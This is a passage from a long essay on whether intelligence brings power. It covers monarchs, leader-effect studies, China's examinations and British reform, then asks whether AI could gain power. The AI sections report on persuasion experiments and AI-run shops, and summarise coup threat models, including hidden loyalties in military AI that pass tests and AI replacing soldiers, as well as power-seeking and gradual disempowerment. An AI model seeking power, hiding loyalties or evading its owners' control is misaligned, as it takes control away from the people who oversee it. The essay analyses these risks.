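Ottinger and Voigtländer also compared rulers of the same state, using the 238 reigns with a known inbreeding coefficient. One SD more inbreeding lowered a ruler's rated ability by 0.31 SDs and the state's performance by 0.25 SDs. If inbreeding harmed states only by making rulers less able, then one SD of ability raises performance by 0.25 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.8 SDs. The last row of the table uses this method, while the middle row directly compares more and less able rulers.

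| Change in the ruler | State performance | Territory | Urban population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SD more inbreeding | -0.25 SD | -5% | -4% |
| One SD more ability, simple comparison | +0.62 SD | +11% | +10% |
| One SD more ability, estimated from inbreeding | +0.8 SD | +16% | +14% |

These effects are large for a single reign but imprecise, and the true figure for territory could easily be anywhere from 7% to 25%. Ottinger and Voigtländer calculate that if Spain's rulers had been no more inbred than Prussia's, Spain would have gained 58% in European territory between 1500 and 1790 instead of losing 7%. That calculation is speculative because it repeats the same gain over 12 reigns and ignores how Spain's rivals would have responded.

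States with abler rulers had sounder finances, better administration, and more law and order. They fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles, so these rulers may have been better at choosing which wars to fight. Most of the gain in urban population came from new territory, and towns within existing borders grew no faster than under other rulers. The evidence that able rulers made their states more powerful is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made their subjects richer. In six states with yearly estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability did raise annual economic growth per person by about 0.2 percentage points, but economic figures for those centuries are rough.

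### Was it really intelligence?

The method fails if inbreeding went with bad outcomes for some reason other than the ruler's ability. For example, a dynasty in trouble might have married within the family for safety, and its more inbred heir then inherited the trouble. To test this, Ottinger and Voigtländer removed the part of each ruler's inbreeding that came from how closely the parents were related. The remaining inbreeding came from marriages at least a generation earlier, before the crisis that might have influenced the parents' match. The estimated effects were at least as large, with one SD of ability raising performance by 0.82 SDs and territory by about 21%.

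Woods's ratings are a more serious weakness. In *Supplement to History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer had an assistant use encyclopedias to grade 171 of the rulers without consulting Woods. The assistant gave the same grade in 98 cases and the opposite one in 20, and the two sets of grades correlated at 0.52. In 1936, the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported higher correlations, of 0.73 to 0.82, between Woods's grades and those of other graders. But graders who rely on the same historians will share the historians' mistakes, so even close agreement doesn't show that the grades are right.

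States lost territory under inbred rulers, and this finding does not depend on anyone's rating of the rulers' ability, so there is good evidence that inbred rulers were bad for their states. The evidence that low intelligence was the reason is weaker. If a king lost provinces because he was too ill to govern, historians might have called him a fool, and anyone using this method would then attribute the losses to low intelligence instead of illness.

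Ottinger and Voigtländer looked for such alternatives and found no significant link between inbreeding and height, strength, lifespan or number of children. More inbred rulers did tend to have worse non-cognitive traits, such as emotional instability. In an exploratory analysis, they estimated that cognitive ability accounted for about three quarters of inbreeding's effect on the state, and these other traits for much less. However, they scored non-cognitive traits from whatever adjectives Woods happened to use, and gave a ruler a neutral score if Woods used none. This crude measure probably makes temperament look less important than it was.

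The harm also came mainly from the most inbred 30% of rulers. Excluding rulers at least as inbred as the child of an uncle and niece raised the estimates for territory and urban population, so a few extreme cases like Carlos II don't alone explain the result. The study is still better evidence that dull rulers do damage than that brilliant rulers do more good than sensible ones.

### Parliaments

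A ruler's ability affected the state only when there were no substantial limits on the ruler's authority. Among kings without such limits, an increase of one standard deviation in ability meant about 14% more territory and 16% more urban population. Ability made almost no difference among kings who did face limits, usually from a parliament. In England, the link between a monarch's ability and the state's performance was about as strong as in France and Spain until 1600, and then disappeared as Parliament gained power.

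A strong parliament limits both the harm a bad king can do and the good a capable one can do. This result rests on few cases, because only about 5% of the reigns, or roughly 17, count as constrained. It held up when Ottinger and Voigtländer instead measured constraint by how often parliaments met, and it fits Jones and Olken's finding that modern autocrats affect growth more than democratic leaders do.

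### Leaders who make no detectable difference

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that uses all leaders, not just those who died in office. They first calculate how much of the variation in growth is associated with who was in charge. Some of this association could be chance, because growth tends to come in good and bad spells, and some leaders will happen to serve during a good one. So they shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keep the length of each leader's time in office, and recalculate the figure. If leaders matter, growth should change when the leader actually changed, so the true order should account for more of the variation than the shuffled ones.

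Chance variation can easily be mistaken for the effect of a leader. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors, the mayors still seemed to account for 61% of the variation in employment growth. The actual terms gave practically the same figure, so there was no sign that mayors affected employment.

Berry and Fowler tested whether national leaders affected economic growth between 1876 and 2010 by randomly shuffling the leaders' dates in office. The true dates explained growth better than 997 of 1,000 shuffles. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which matches Jones and Olken's estimate. The effect was about 2 points in countries that were always autocracies, though chance can't quite be ruled out, and they found no effect in countries that were always democracies. American governors affected state revenue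 and property crime but not income or employment. The study also found little evidence that chief executives affected their companies' results, but clear evidence that sports coaches affected their teams' results.

Ability may matter even when the test finds no effect, because the test reliably detects only fairly large effects and compares only people who were chosen. If voters or boards always choose someone competent, the leaders will perform alike, even if a random person would do much worse. Besley and Reynal-Querol found in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?* that democracies are about 20% more likely than autocracies to select highly educated leaders, which may make their leaders more alike. Selection could also explain why replacing one chief executive with another seems to matter little, while appointing an heir clearly damaged Danish family firms. Heirs and hereditary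 kings get their positions by birth, so nothing screens out the least able.

### Ability that nobody can see

Even where leaders matter, it is very hard to tell which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each of 646 national leaders since 1950 had added to growth, allowing for luck, regional trends and how the country did under its other leaders. They could not distinguish 602 of these leaders from one who made no difference. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect, at about 3 percentage points a year. Deng Xiaoping, famous for China's boom, was among the 602, partly because China's growth is erratic and partly because it was also fast under most of its other leaders.

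Easterly and Pennings found that average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide to the leader's contribution than assuming that all leaders are equally good. In their simulations, leaders with an extra point of growth in office had contributed only 0.18 points more on average. They also found that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to stand out. Autocrats' effects seemed to vary somewhat more, but growth in their countries was also almost twice as erratic, which makes the effects harder to see. The claim that democratic leaders matter less is therefore less certain than the other two studies suggest.

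Intelligence may have little effect on who becomes ruler but a large effect on what they do with power. Hereditary monarchy is the clearest case, because birth decided who ruled, yet abler kings gained more territory. Carlos II's incapacity did Spain great harm, but he stayed on the throne for 35 years, until he died.

Even where people choose their rulers, they may fail to keep the able ones, because results reveal so little about ability. Based on Easterly and Pennings's figures, a leader whose effect on growth is one standard deviation above average still has about a one-in-four chance of below-average growth over a five-year term. Supporters who judge by growth will therefore often drop a good ruler or keep a bad one, and supporters who mainly want private rewards may not care about growth.

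## Have examinations put the most intelligent people in power?

A ruler's results are such weak evidence of ability that a state might do better to test people before giving them power. Plato proposed this in the *Republic*, around 375 BC. He compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and dismiss the one man who understands navigation, calling him a stargazer. In his ideal city, the ablest children would face repeated tests. Those who kept passing would study mathematics for ten years and philosophy for five, spend fifteen years in lesser posts, and begin to rule at 50. They would own no property and would rather study than rule, so they would have little reason to abuse their position.

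Plato never explained well how philosophers would gain power. He admitted that philosophers would have to become kings, or kings philosophers, and that either would take great luck. China later selected officials by examination for 1,300 years, but its emperors never opened their own position to competition.

### China's imperial examinations

The Sui dynasty introduced the examinations in 605, and they became the main route into government under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties. A man first took a licensing examination in his prefecture. Passing it exempted him from taxes and corporal punishment and let him take the provincial examination, but did not give him a post. Passing the provincial examination made him eligible for minor office. The last stage took place in the capital under the emperor's supervision, and many who passed it went on to senior posts.

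Few candidates passed. Bai and Jia (2015) report in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* that at least two million men registered for each licensing examination in the middle of the Qing period, and about 30,000 passed. The final examination produced about 27,000 graduates in 112 sittings, or roughly 240 per sitting.

Candidates in China's imperial examinations wrote about the Confucian classics, which meant memorising some 400,000 characters. From the Ming period they had to use the "eight-legged essay", which had eight fixed sections and a set number of paired sentences. Clerks copied out each essay so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. But according to *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (Elman, 2014), examiners had too many essays to read them all carefully, and the final rankings were haphazard.

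We can only roughly estimate how intelligent these men were, because none of them took an intelligence test. About one man graduated at the highest level for every 8,000 who registered for a single round at the lowest. If examination performance correlated with intelligence at 0.5, the graduates would have been about 2 SDs more intelligent than the average candidate. If the correlation was 0.3, the gap would have been about 1.2 SDs, similar to the gap between Swedish doctors and other Swedish men. The real gap was probably a little smaller, because men sat the examinations repeatedly, so there were fewer candidates than registrations.

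Allowing candidates to retake the examinations also rewarded persistence. Huang's *The exam that broke society* describes Gui Youguang, who failed the provincial examination six times before passing it at 34. He obtained the highest degree at 59 and died six years later. Among 11,706 Ming candidates, the average age at passing the final stage was 32.

### Who could compete

The examinations excluded women, Buddhist and Daoist clergy, the clerks who worked in county offices, and people in occupations considered unclean. Merchants' sons could compete from the Ming period onwards. Most other men were free to enter, but they needed years of private teaching in a written language that nobody spoke. One estimate, based on a single region, is that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres to support one candidate at the lowest level, and that 30 to 40% of households had that much land. Clans sometimes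 paid for a promising boy from a poor family.

Historians disagree about how much the examinations helped men of humble birth. Huang cites Ping-ti Ho's finding that more than half of provincial graduates had no ancestor with the degree. Elman replies, in effect, that these men were seldom poor. Peasants, artisans and traders made up 90% of the population but were not among the highest graduates. Both can be right, since a man with no graduate among his ancestors could still be the son of a rich merchant. The examinations circulated office among perhaps the richest third of families, a system still far more open than hereditary office.

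The government also did not simply take the highest scorers. Candidates from the prosperous south did so well that in 1425 the Ming reserved 40% of the highest degrees for northerners.

### Officials and emperors

The examinations largely decided who held high office below the emperor. According to Huang, all but one of the Ming dynasty's chief ministers had passed them, and Bai and Jia find that over 90% of about 4,200 key Qing officials held the highest degree.

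The throne passed by birth or conquest. The founder of the Ming was an orphaned peasant who won a civil war. The Manchus later conquered China and resumed the examinations almost at once, because they needed Chinese officials to run the country. Under the Ming, Zhang Juzheng, who had obtained the highest degree in 1547, came about as close to ruling as an official could. He ran the government for ten years while the Wanli emperor was young. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his titles and confiscated his family's property.

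Some of the most powerful men in China in the 19th and early 20th centuries had failed the examinations. Hong Xiuquan failed the licensing examination four times before he led the Taiping Rebellion, held Nanjing for eleven years and came close to overthrowing the Qing. Yuan Shikai, who became president after the dynasty fell, had failed twice and risen through the army.

Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the system kept emperors secure by occupying able men. They spent their youth preparing to serve the state, so commerce, religion and independent scholarship lost the people who might have organised them into rival powers. The curriculum also taught obedience to the ruler. Britain and the United States introduced civil service examinations only after they had strong legislatures, parties and courts, so officials there always had rivals for power.

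The economic historian Debin Ma, who reviewed Huang's book for the Taipei Times (2024), admires its account of the examinations but disputes parts of the history. Huang thinks the system decayed under the Qing, partly because the Manchus disliked losing to Chinese candidates. Ma replies that the Manchus had their own quota and had nearly perfected the system as an instrument of control. If so, that strengthens Huang's main argument. Ma's more serious objection is that Huang's evidence that technology stagnated as the examinations spread relies on a database that mixes very different inventions under uncertain definitions.

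The claim that the state monopolised talent also goes too far. The examinations took up a great deal of educated men's time, but the state employed only about 20,000 officials. Millions of these men failed and became teachers, doctors, printers or merchants.

### The end of the examinations

In September 1905, the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished the examinations. Reformers had blamed the old curriculum for China's military defeats and wanted modern schools instead. Cixi had entered the palace as a concubine and had dominated the court for most of four decades, though women could not take the examinations.

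When China abolished its civil service examinations in 1905, many people lost their best hope of advancement. Bai and Jia (2016) tested whether this helped cause the 1911 revolution. Each of the 262 prefectures they studied had a fixed quota of passes at the licensing level. Quotas did not keep up with changes in population, so a man's chances depended a good deal on where he lived. If men revolted because they had lost this hope, revolutionary activity should have risen most where quotas had been largest relative to population.

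The 2015 draft used the home prefectures of 1,277 revolutionaries who joined between 1900 and 1906. After the examinations were abolished, one standard deviation more places per head raised the chance that a prefecture produced a revolutionary in a given year by 7.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 16%. Prefectures with larger quotas were also more likely to have early uprisings in 1911. Quotas did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901 broke out, so these prefectures had not been more rebellious in general.

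The membership lists end in 1906, little more than a year after the examinations were abolished, and the uprisings of 1911 have no earlier counterpart. The result is still good evidence that the examinations had helped keep ambitious men loyal. This fits selectorate theory, which holds that a ruler is safer when many people hope for a place in the ruling group and few have one.

### Britain's reform

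Britain selected its officials by patronage until well into the 19th century. In 1854, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan complained in a report that the civil service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable", and recommended open competitive examinations, which departments resisted. A parliamentary committee heard of one case in which a lunatic had been appointed to a clerkship.

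The government made open competition the normal route into the civil service in 1870, though an MP protested that the change was "more nominal than real", according to Hansard. He was partly right. From records of nearly 10,000 new civil servants, Brufal (2026) found in *The dynamics of institutional change* that patronage accounted for more than 99% of appointments before the reform and still for 30 to 50% afterwards. Departments adopted examinations mainly for routine work and kept patronage for the more powerful jobs, which called for discretion, confidentiality or policy-making.

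The reformers also did not intend to hand government to the cleverest people of every class. William Gladstone wrote in 1854 that open competition would strengthen the ties between "the higher classes and the possession of administrative power". In *Efficiency and Counter-Revolution*, Ellis shows that the examination for the best posts favoured men from Oxford and Cambridge, and argues that the reformers wanted officials who would defend the state because the European revolutions of 1848 had alarmed them.

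Patronage did cause harm. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) studied the governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the minister in London could appoint whomever he liked. Governors who shared his ancestry, aristocratic rank or schooling got colonies where the governor's salary was 10% higher. They also raised 4% less revenue, mostly because they gave settlers more tax exemptions. Both gaps disappeared after a reform in 1930 limited the minister's discretion.

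Xu found that the same governor in the same colony did worse when he had a friend in London, presumably because he had less to fear from doing badly. Xu could make this comparison because ministers changed while governors served fixed terms, as Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* explains. The governor's ability was the same in both periods, so the result doesn't show that merit selection finds abler people, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that.

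### Promotion in China today

China still uses examinations to control entry to its bureaucracy. In 2023, almost 2.6 million people applied to take the civil service examination for 37,100 posts. The success rate of about 1.4% was close to that of the old licensing examination. Nearly 13 million people took the college entrance examination, the gaokao, that year.

The gaokao affects pay more clearly than it affects power. Ruixue Jia and Hongbin Li surveyed about 40,000 Chinese graduates between 2010 and 2015 and compared those who had scored just above and just below the cut-off for elite universities. Those above it earned noticeably more in their first jobs, but scoring above the cut-off did not guarantee them a place in the elite, as measured by occupation, industry and type of employer. Xi Jinping never took the gaokao; he entered university on a recommendation in 1975, while it was suspended.

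Once officials are in post, promotion depends on superiors, and researchers disagree about what superiors reward. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) studied rank within the party elite and found no evidence that officials rose by delivering economic growth, according to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *How to get ahead in China's Communist Party*. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all helped officials rise.

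*Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2015) found that growth did help provincial leaders win promotion, but it helped those with connections much more. The study covered 1993 to 2009 and counted a leader as connected if he had once worked alongside a current top politician. This could explain some of the disagreement, because an effect concentrated among connected leaders is easy to miss in an average over everyone. The two studies also measured different outcomes, one party rank and the other promotion to national office.

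Jia and colleagues suggest that connections make junior officials loyal, so a leader can promote able ones without creating rivals. This would avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence that many rulers face. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter*, similarly expected performance to matter more in local government, where able officials pose little threat to the people at the top.

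### Experts in elected governments

The entrance examination for France's École nationale d'administration (ENA) is the best example of a test that led to the highest office. Charles de Gaulle's government founded the school in 1945 to recruit senior officials by competitive examination. ENA admitted only about a hundred French students a year, yet four of the eight presidents since 1959 were graduates: Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, Jacques Chirac, François Hollande and Emmanuel Macron.

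They still had to win elections, which many other graduates never tried or failed to do. As with American leaders from famous universities, it is hard to tell how much they owed to ability and how much to the school's contacts and prestige. After the "yellow vest" protests, in which many people attacked ENA as a symbol of a remote elite, Macron replaced it in 2022 with the Institut national du service public, which also selects by examination.

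Italy has several times given power to experts who had not won an election. In November 2011, during a debt crisis, the president appointed the economist Mario Monti as prime minister, with a cabinet of people from outside party politics. Monti resigned a year later, when Silvio Berlusconi's party withdrew its support. He then ran for election, and his coalition won about 10% of the vote. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, took office in February 2021 with the backing of nearly every large party and resigned in July 2022 after three of them stopped supporting him. Both men were highly regarded for their expertise, but they governed only as long as the parties in parliament found them useful. Swedish parties promote abler candidates from within, which seems to be a more durable way to put fairly intelligent people in office.

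The British sociologist Michael Young imagined what would happen if tests really decided who ruled. In *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), which popularized the word "meritocracy", Britain gives power to people according to IQ plus effort. The new elite believe they deserve everything they have. The working class loses its ablest children to the elite, and with them its natural leaders, and those left behind can no longer blame bad luck for their position. The smug narrator dies in a revolt in 2034. Plato expected the wise to rule for everyone's benefit, but Young thought that winning a fair contest might make the new rulers care less about the losers. He meant the book as satire and later complained that politicians used "meritocracy" as praise.

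No state has used examinations to put its most intelligent people in power. Examinations have given rulers capable and often loyal administrators, but the people who could set or abolish the examinations, or overrule those who passed them, have usually gained that power through birth, war or votes.

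## Which of these advantages could an AI copy, acquire or do without?

The men who passed China's imperial examinations worked for emperors who had never taken them. Some people expect very intelligent AI to end up in a similar position, doing excellent work for whoever controls it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, and has little to do with being good at the valuable tasks, such as coding, on which developers train AI. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink humanity.

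Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had already made a similar argument. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and AI may have little of any of these. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American is better off because of what millions of other people have discovered and built. How much an AI could benefit from this would depend on what people allowed it to do. Grace still regards the risk of a catastrophe as a reasonable concern, and she guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating.

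Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, accept in *Isn't intelligence overrated?* that clever people don't run the world. But by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, and they point out that charisma comes from the brain, just as engineering skill does. An AI with that kind of intelligence could both sway a crowd and design a rocket.

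### How much of the dispute is about words?

Some of this disagreement is only about the definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares count charm as part of intelligence, although IQ tests don't measure it. Both sides think software could have charm. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has.

No sensible definition of intelligence includes money, office or allies. An exact copy of a president's brain would have the president's charm, but it could not give orders to the army, because soldiers obey the person who holds the office. The remaining factual disagreements are whether training on technical work also produces social skill, and how far skill alone can get an AI what only other people can give it.

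It is also unclear how well the research on humans applies to minds far outside the human range. At a correlation of 0.27, the rule from the first section implies that someone 20 SDs above the mean in intelligence would on average be 5.4 SDs above it in power, a level that fewer than 300 people alive would reach. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far, or what 20 SDs would mean for a machine. Grace doubts that a wide gap in intelligence determines who has control, since elephants do not rule gnats. That example seems weak to me, because humans, the most intelligent species, largely decide what happens to elephants.

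### Skills that software could copy

Persuasion is the skill with the best evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for a £1,000 prize. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a neutral chat.

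| Persuader | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when researchers slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

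This is a different skill from charisma, which relies on stories, moral conviction and an animated voice. The study did not test speech, and the AI might lose its advantage in a televised debate, where it could not deliver 294 words in a second. Its effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough to be chance.

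AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. In the same research, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

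That could be very useful to a politician, who often needs supporters to turn up more than they need opponents to change sides. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the researchers paid people to take part. A campaign would first have to get voters to spend several minutes talking to its chatbot. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also concludes that how well AI persuades depends on the setting.

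There is only weak evidence for the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 personal details about its debating opponents. When GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64% of the time. However, an *Author Correction* (2026) acknowledges that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal details could be due to chance. In a much larger study of 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

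The same study is the closest thing to a test of Patel's argument. Across the 19 AI models it compared, training a model with ten times as much computing power, which usually makes it more capable in general, made it only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9 when the researchers added a second program that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. Patel therefore seems to be right that general ability brings only a little persuasive skill, but the missing skill was easy to add by other means.

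Persistence is harder to copy than it seems, because software can lose track of what it is doing even though it doesn't get tired. The start-up Andon Labs lets AI agents run real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after people at the lab told it to look up its own rules. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. A lab employee suggested that Mona's earlier orders no longer fitted into the amount of text it could consider at once.

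We would call this a lack of conscientiousness in a person, and conscientiousness is one of the better predictors of who becomes a leader. An AI has this problem mostly because its memory is limited, which developers have strong commercial reasons to fix.

Ambition may be the easiest trait to give an AI. Many very intelligent people never seek power, but an AI's goals come from its training and instructions. Luna, an AI, tries to make a profit because Andon Labs told it to. Someone could give an AI the goal of seeking money or influence in the same way, unless its developer had trained it to refuse.

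AI might also seek power without being told to, because money and influence are useful for almost any long-term goal. Grace replies that they also take a lot of effort to get. For example, she would like a good romance, and controlling the universe might help a little, but seeking that control would be an absurd way to find one. Her reply is convincing for people, who have almost no chance of taking over, but it would be less so for an AI that could take power easily.

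### Money and legal standing

Andon Labs gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a company card and a shop with a three-year lease. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but the shop had not made a profit by August 2026. Mona, an AI running a café in Stockholm, began with $21,000, arranged the electricity, found suppliers and got a permit for outdoor seating. In its first few weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. By November, it was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

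These results are less damning than they look, because no human manager ran a similar café for comparison and plenty of new cafés lose money. Luna also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was well behind the best models by the end of 2026. Simpler businesses have gone better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think humans could do much better than the company's AI-run vending machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

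Even a very profitable shop would not make Luna rich. Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff, and people at the lab carried out the dismissal. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but that the law required a human to sign it. This fits Grace's expectation that AI's earnings will go to its owners, which would leave AI at a severe disadvantage in gaining power gradually.

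Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also stop AI from owning property or running a company. The European Parliament suggested a special legal status for advanced robots in 2017 but opposed legal personality for AI in 2020.

An AI could get around such laws with the help of one willing person, who would own the assets and sign whatever the AI recommended. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might even allow a company with no human members, whose rules commit it to follow a program's decisions. The law therefore does more to prevent an AI from openly owning wealth than from controlling wealth that someone else owns on paper.

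Owners can also switch an AI off or retrain it. In a demonstration for Fortune, one of Andon Labs' agents refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. The journalist was a customer with no authority over the agent, which had also turned down a forged letter on hotel notepaper. The lab itself could presumably still have stopped the agent. If owners stay in control, AI will make them more powerful rather than gain power of its own.

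### Office and trust

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had previously helped people find documents on a government website, and the Albanian Government counted 972,000 interactions with it there. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella is still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it makes decisions by itself. Anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating senior officials of the agency that runs it, reportedly over irregularities in tenders.

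Diella's appointment seems to be symbolic. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be adult citizens of sound mind, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. In October 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt by 39 opposition members of parliament to overturn the decrees behind the appointment. But a headline in the newspaper 24 Orë summarized the court's reasoning as "not an official, but an AI platform". Albanian Daily News reported that the court stressed that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers.

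Unlike Diella, which has a title but no power, an AI that advises officials could have power without holding office, as some human advisers do by setting the agenda. That kind of influence can grow without any change in the law. In 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said he often asked ChatGPT and similar tools for a second opinion.

Grace thinks AI will have trouble earning the trust it needs to gain power, because people cannot check an AI's real goals. They may therefore give an important job to a person with good software, even if an AI working alone would do it slightly better. But people who distrust AI in general may still trust an assistant they use every day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that studies so far have not found messages less persuasive when labelled as AI-written. Grace also worries that persuasive AI could talk people into giving it power.

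### Allies

AI might gain allies more easily than any other advantage. A human leader has to win followers one at a time and keep them satisfied, while an AI can run as many copies of itself as available computers allow. In a reply to Patel's essay, one reader imagines thousands of copies working together, each with a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people.

AI agents already work in teams. Lichtenberg reports that each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent, with other agents under it that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. The lab set these agents up to work together, so their cooperation is not evidence that copies of an AI would side with one another against people.

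An AI with a million copies of itself would still need some human allies. The copies can't vote, testify in court or do anything else that legally requires a person, and people can shut down the computers they run on.

### Height, face and family

Height is of little use to an AI, and its makers can give it any face or voice they choose. Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing the government. Bisha says she licensed them only for the website's assistant. A developer could instead design a face that most people think looks competent. The advantage would probably shrink if every candidate's campaign used such faces.

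An AI also has no parents to inherit from, but its developer can give it much of what a rich family gives a child, including money, contacts and a famous name. Hundreds of millions of people already use the best-known chatbots every week, a larger audience than all but very few heirs start with.

### Rulers who need no soldiers

Every ruler so far has needed people to carry the weapons and run the offices, and those people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle for a human ruler.

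"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military systems that pass the army's tests and later turn on the government. Or a few people could get sole access to AI that is far better than any other at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain more and more power. According to the paper, such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

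In selectorate theory, a ruler who cuts the number of supporters he needs from 1,000 to 10 saves hardly anything, because a challenger can then offer each of the ten a hundred times as much. If machines that nobody could bribe replaced those supporters, the ruler would no longer have to outbid challengers for loyalty.

Whoever can change a machine's instructions controls it. A ruler who replaced his guards with machines would depend on the engineers who maintain the software and the companies that supply the chips. Since few people could do those jobs, they would be hard to replace and could demand a lot. AI might eventually do this work too, but until then the soldiers he planned to replace would still have their weapons and a good reason to stop him. Even in Ukraine, where drones do much of the killing, people still build, launch and mostly steer them.

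Opponents of a coup would have AI as well. Grace describes a possible future where brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers and little changes, though she guesses that AI has a lot of room to outdo people. This balance would require both sides to have similarly good AI, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their best systems with several parts of government and check those systems for hidden loyalties. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if both sides use the same company's AI, the company could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions the AI will argue for.

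### Losing power without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their power even if no AI tried to take it and nobody staged a coup. Governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work and AI owners paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Some oil-rich states already ignore their citizens fairly easily because they don't depend on them for revenue.

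Each step could look sensible to the company or ministry that took it, and those that refused might fall behind their competitors. So even if automated firms win in ordinary commercial ways, as Patel predicts, people could still lose control to them without any AI having a politician's charm or ambition.

One objection is that people would still have votes. Democracies pay generous pensions to people who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. Norway has become very rich from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, which shows that strong institutions can survive large revenues that the state didn't have to collect from its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to teach, staff its hospitals and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that votes count only as long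 as officials, courts and the media uphold the rules, and that AI may gradually take over much of that work too.
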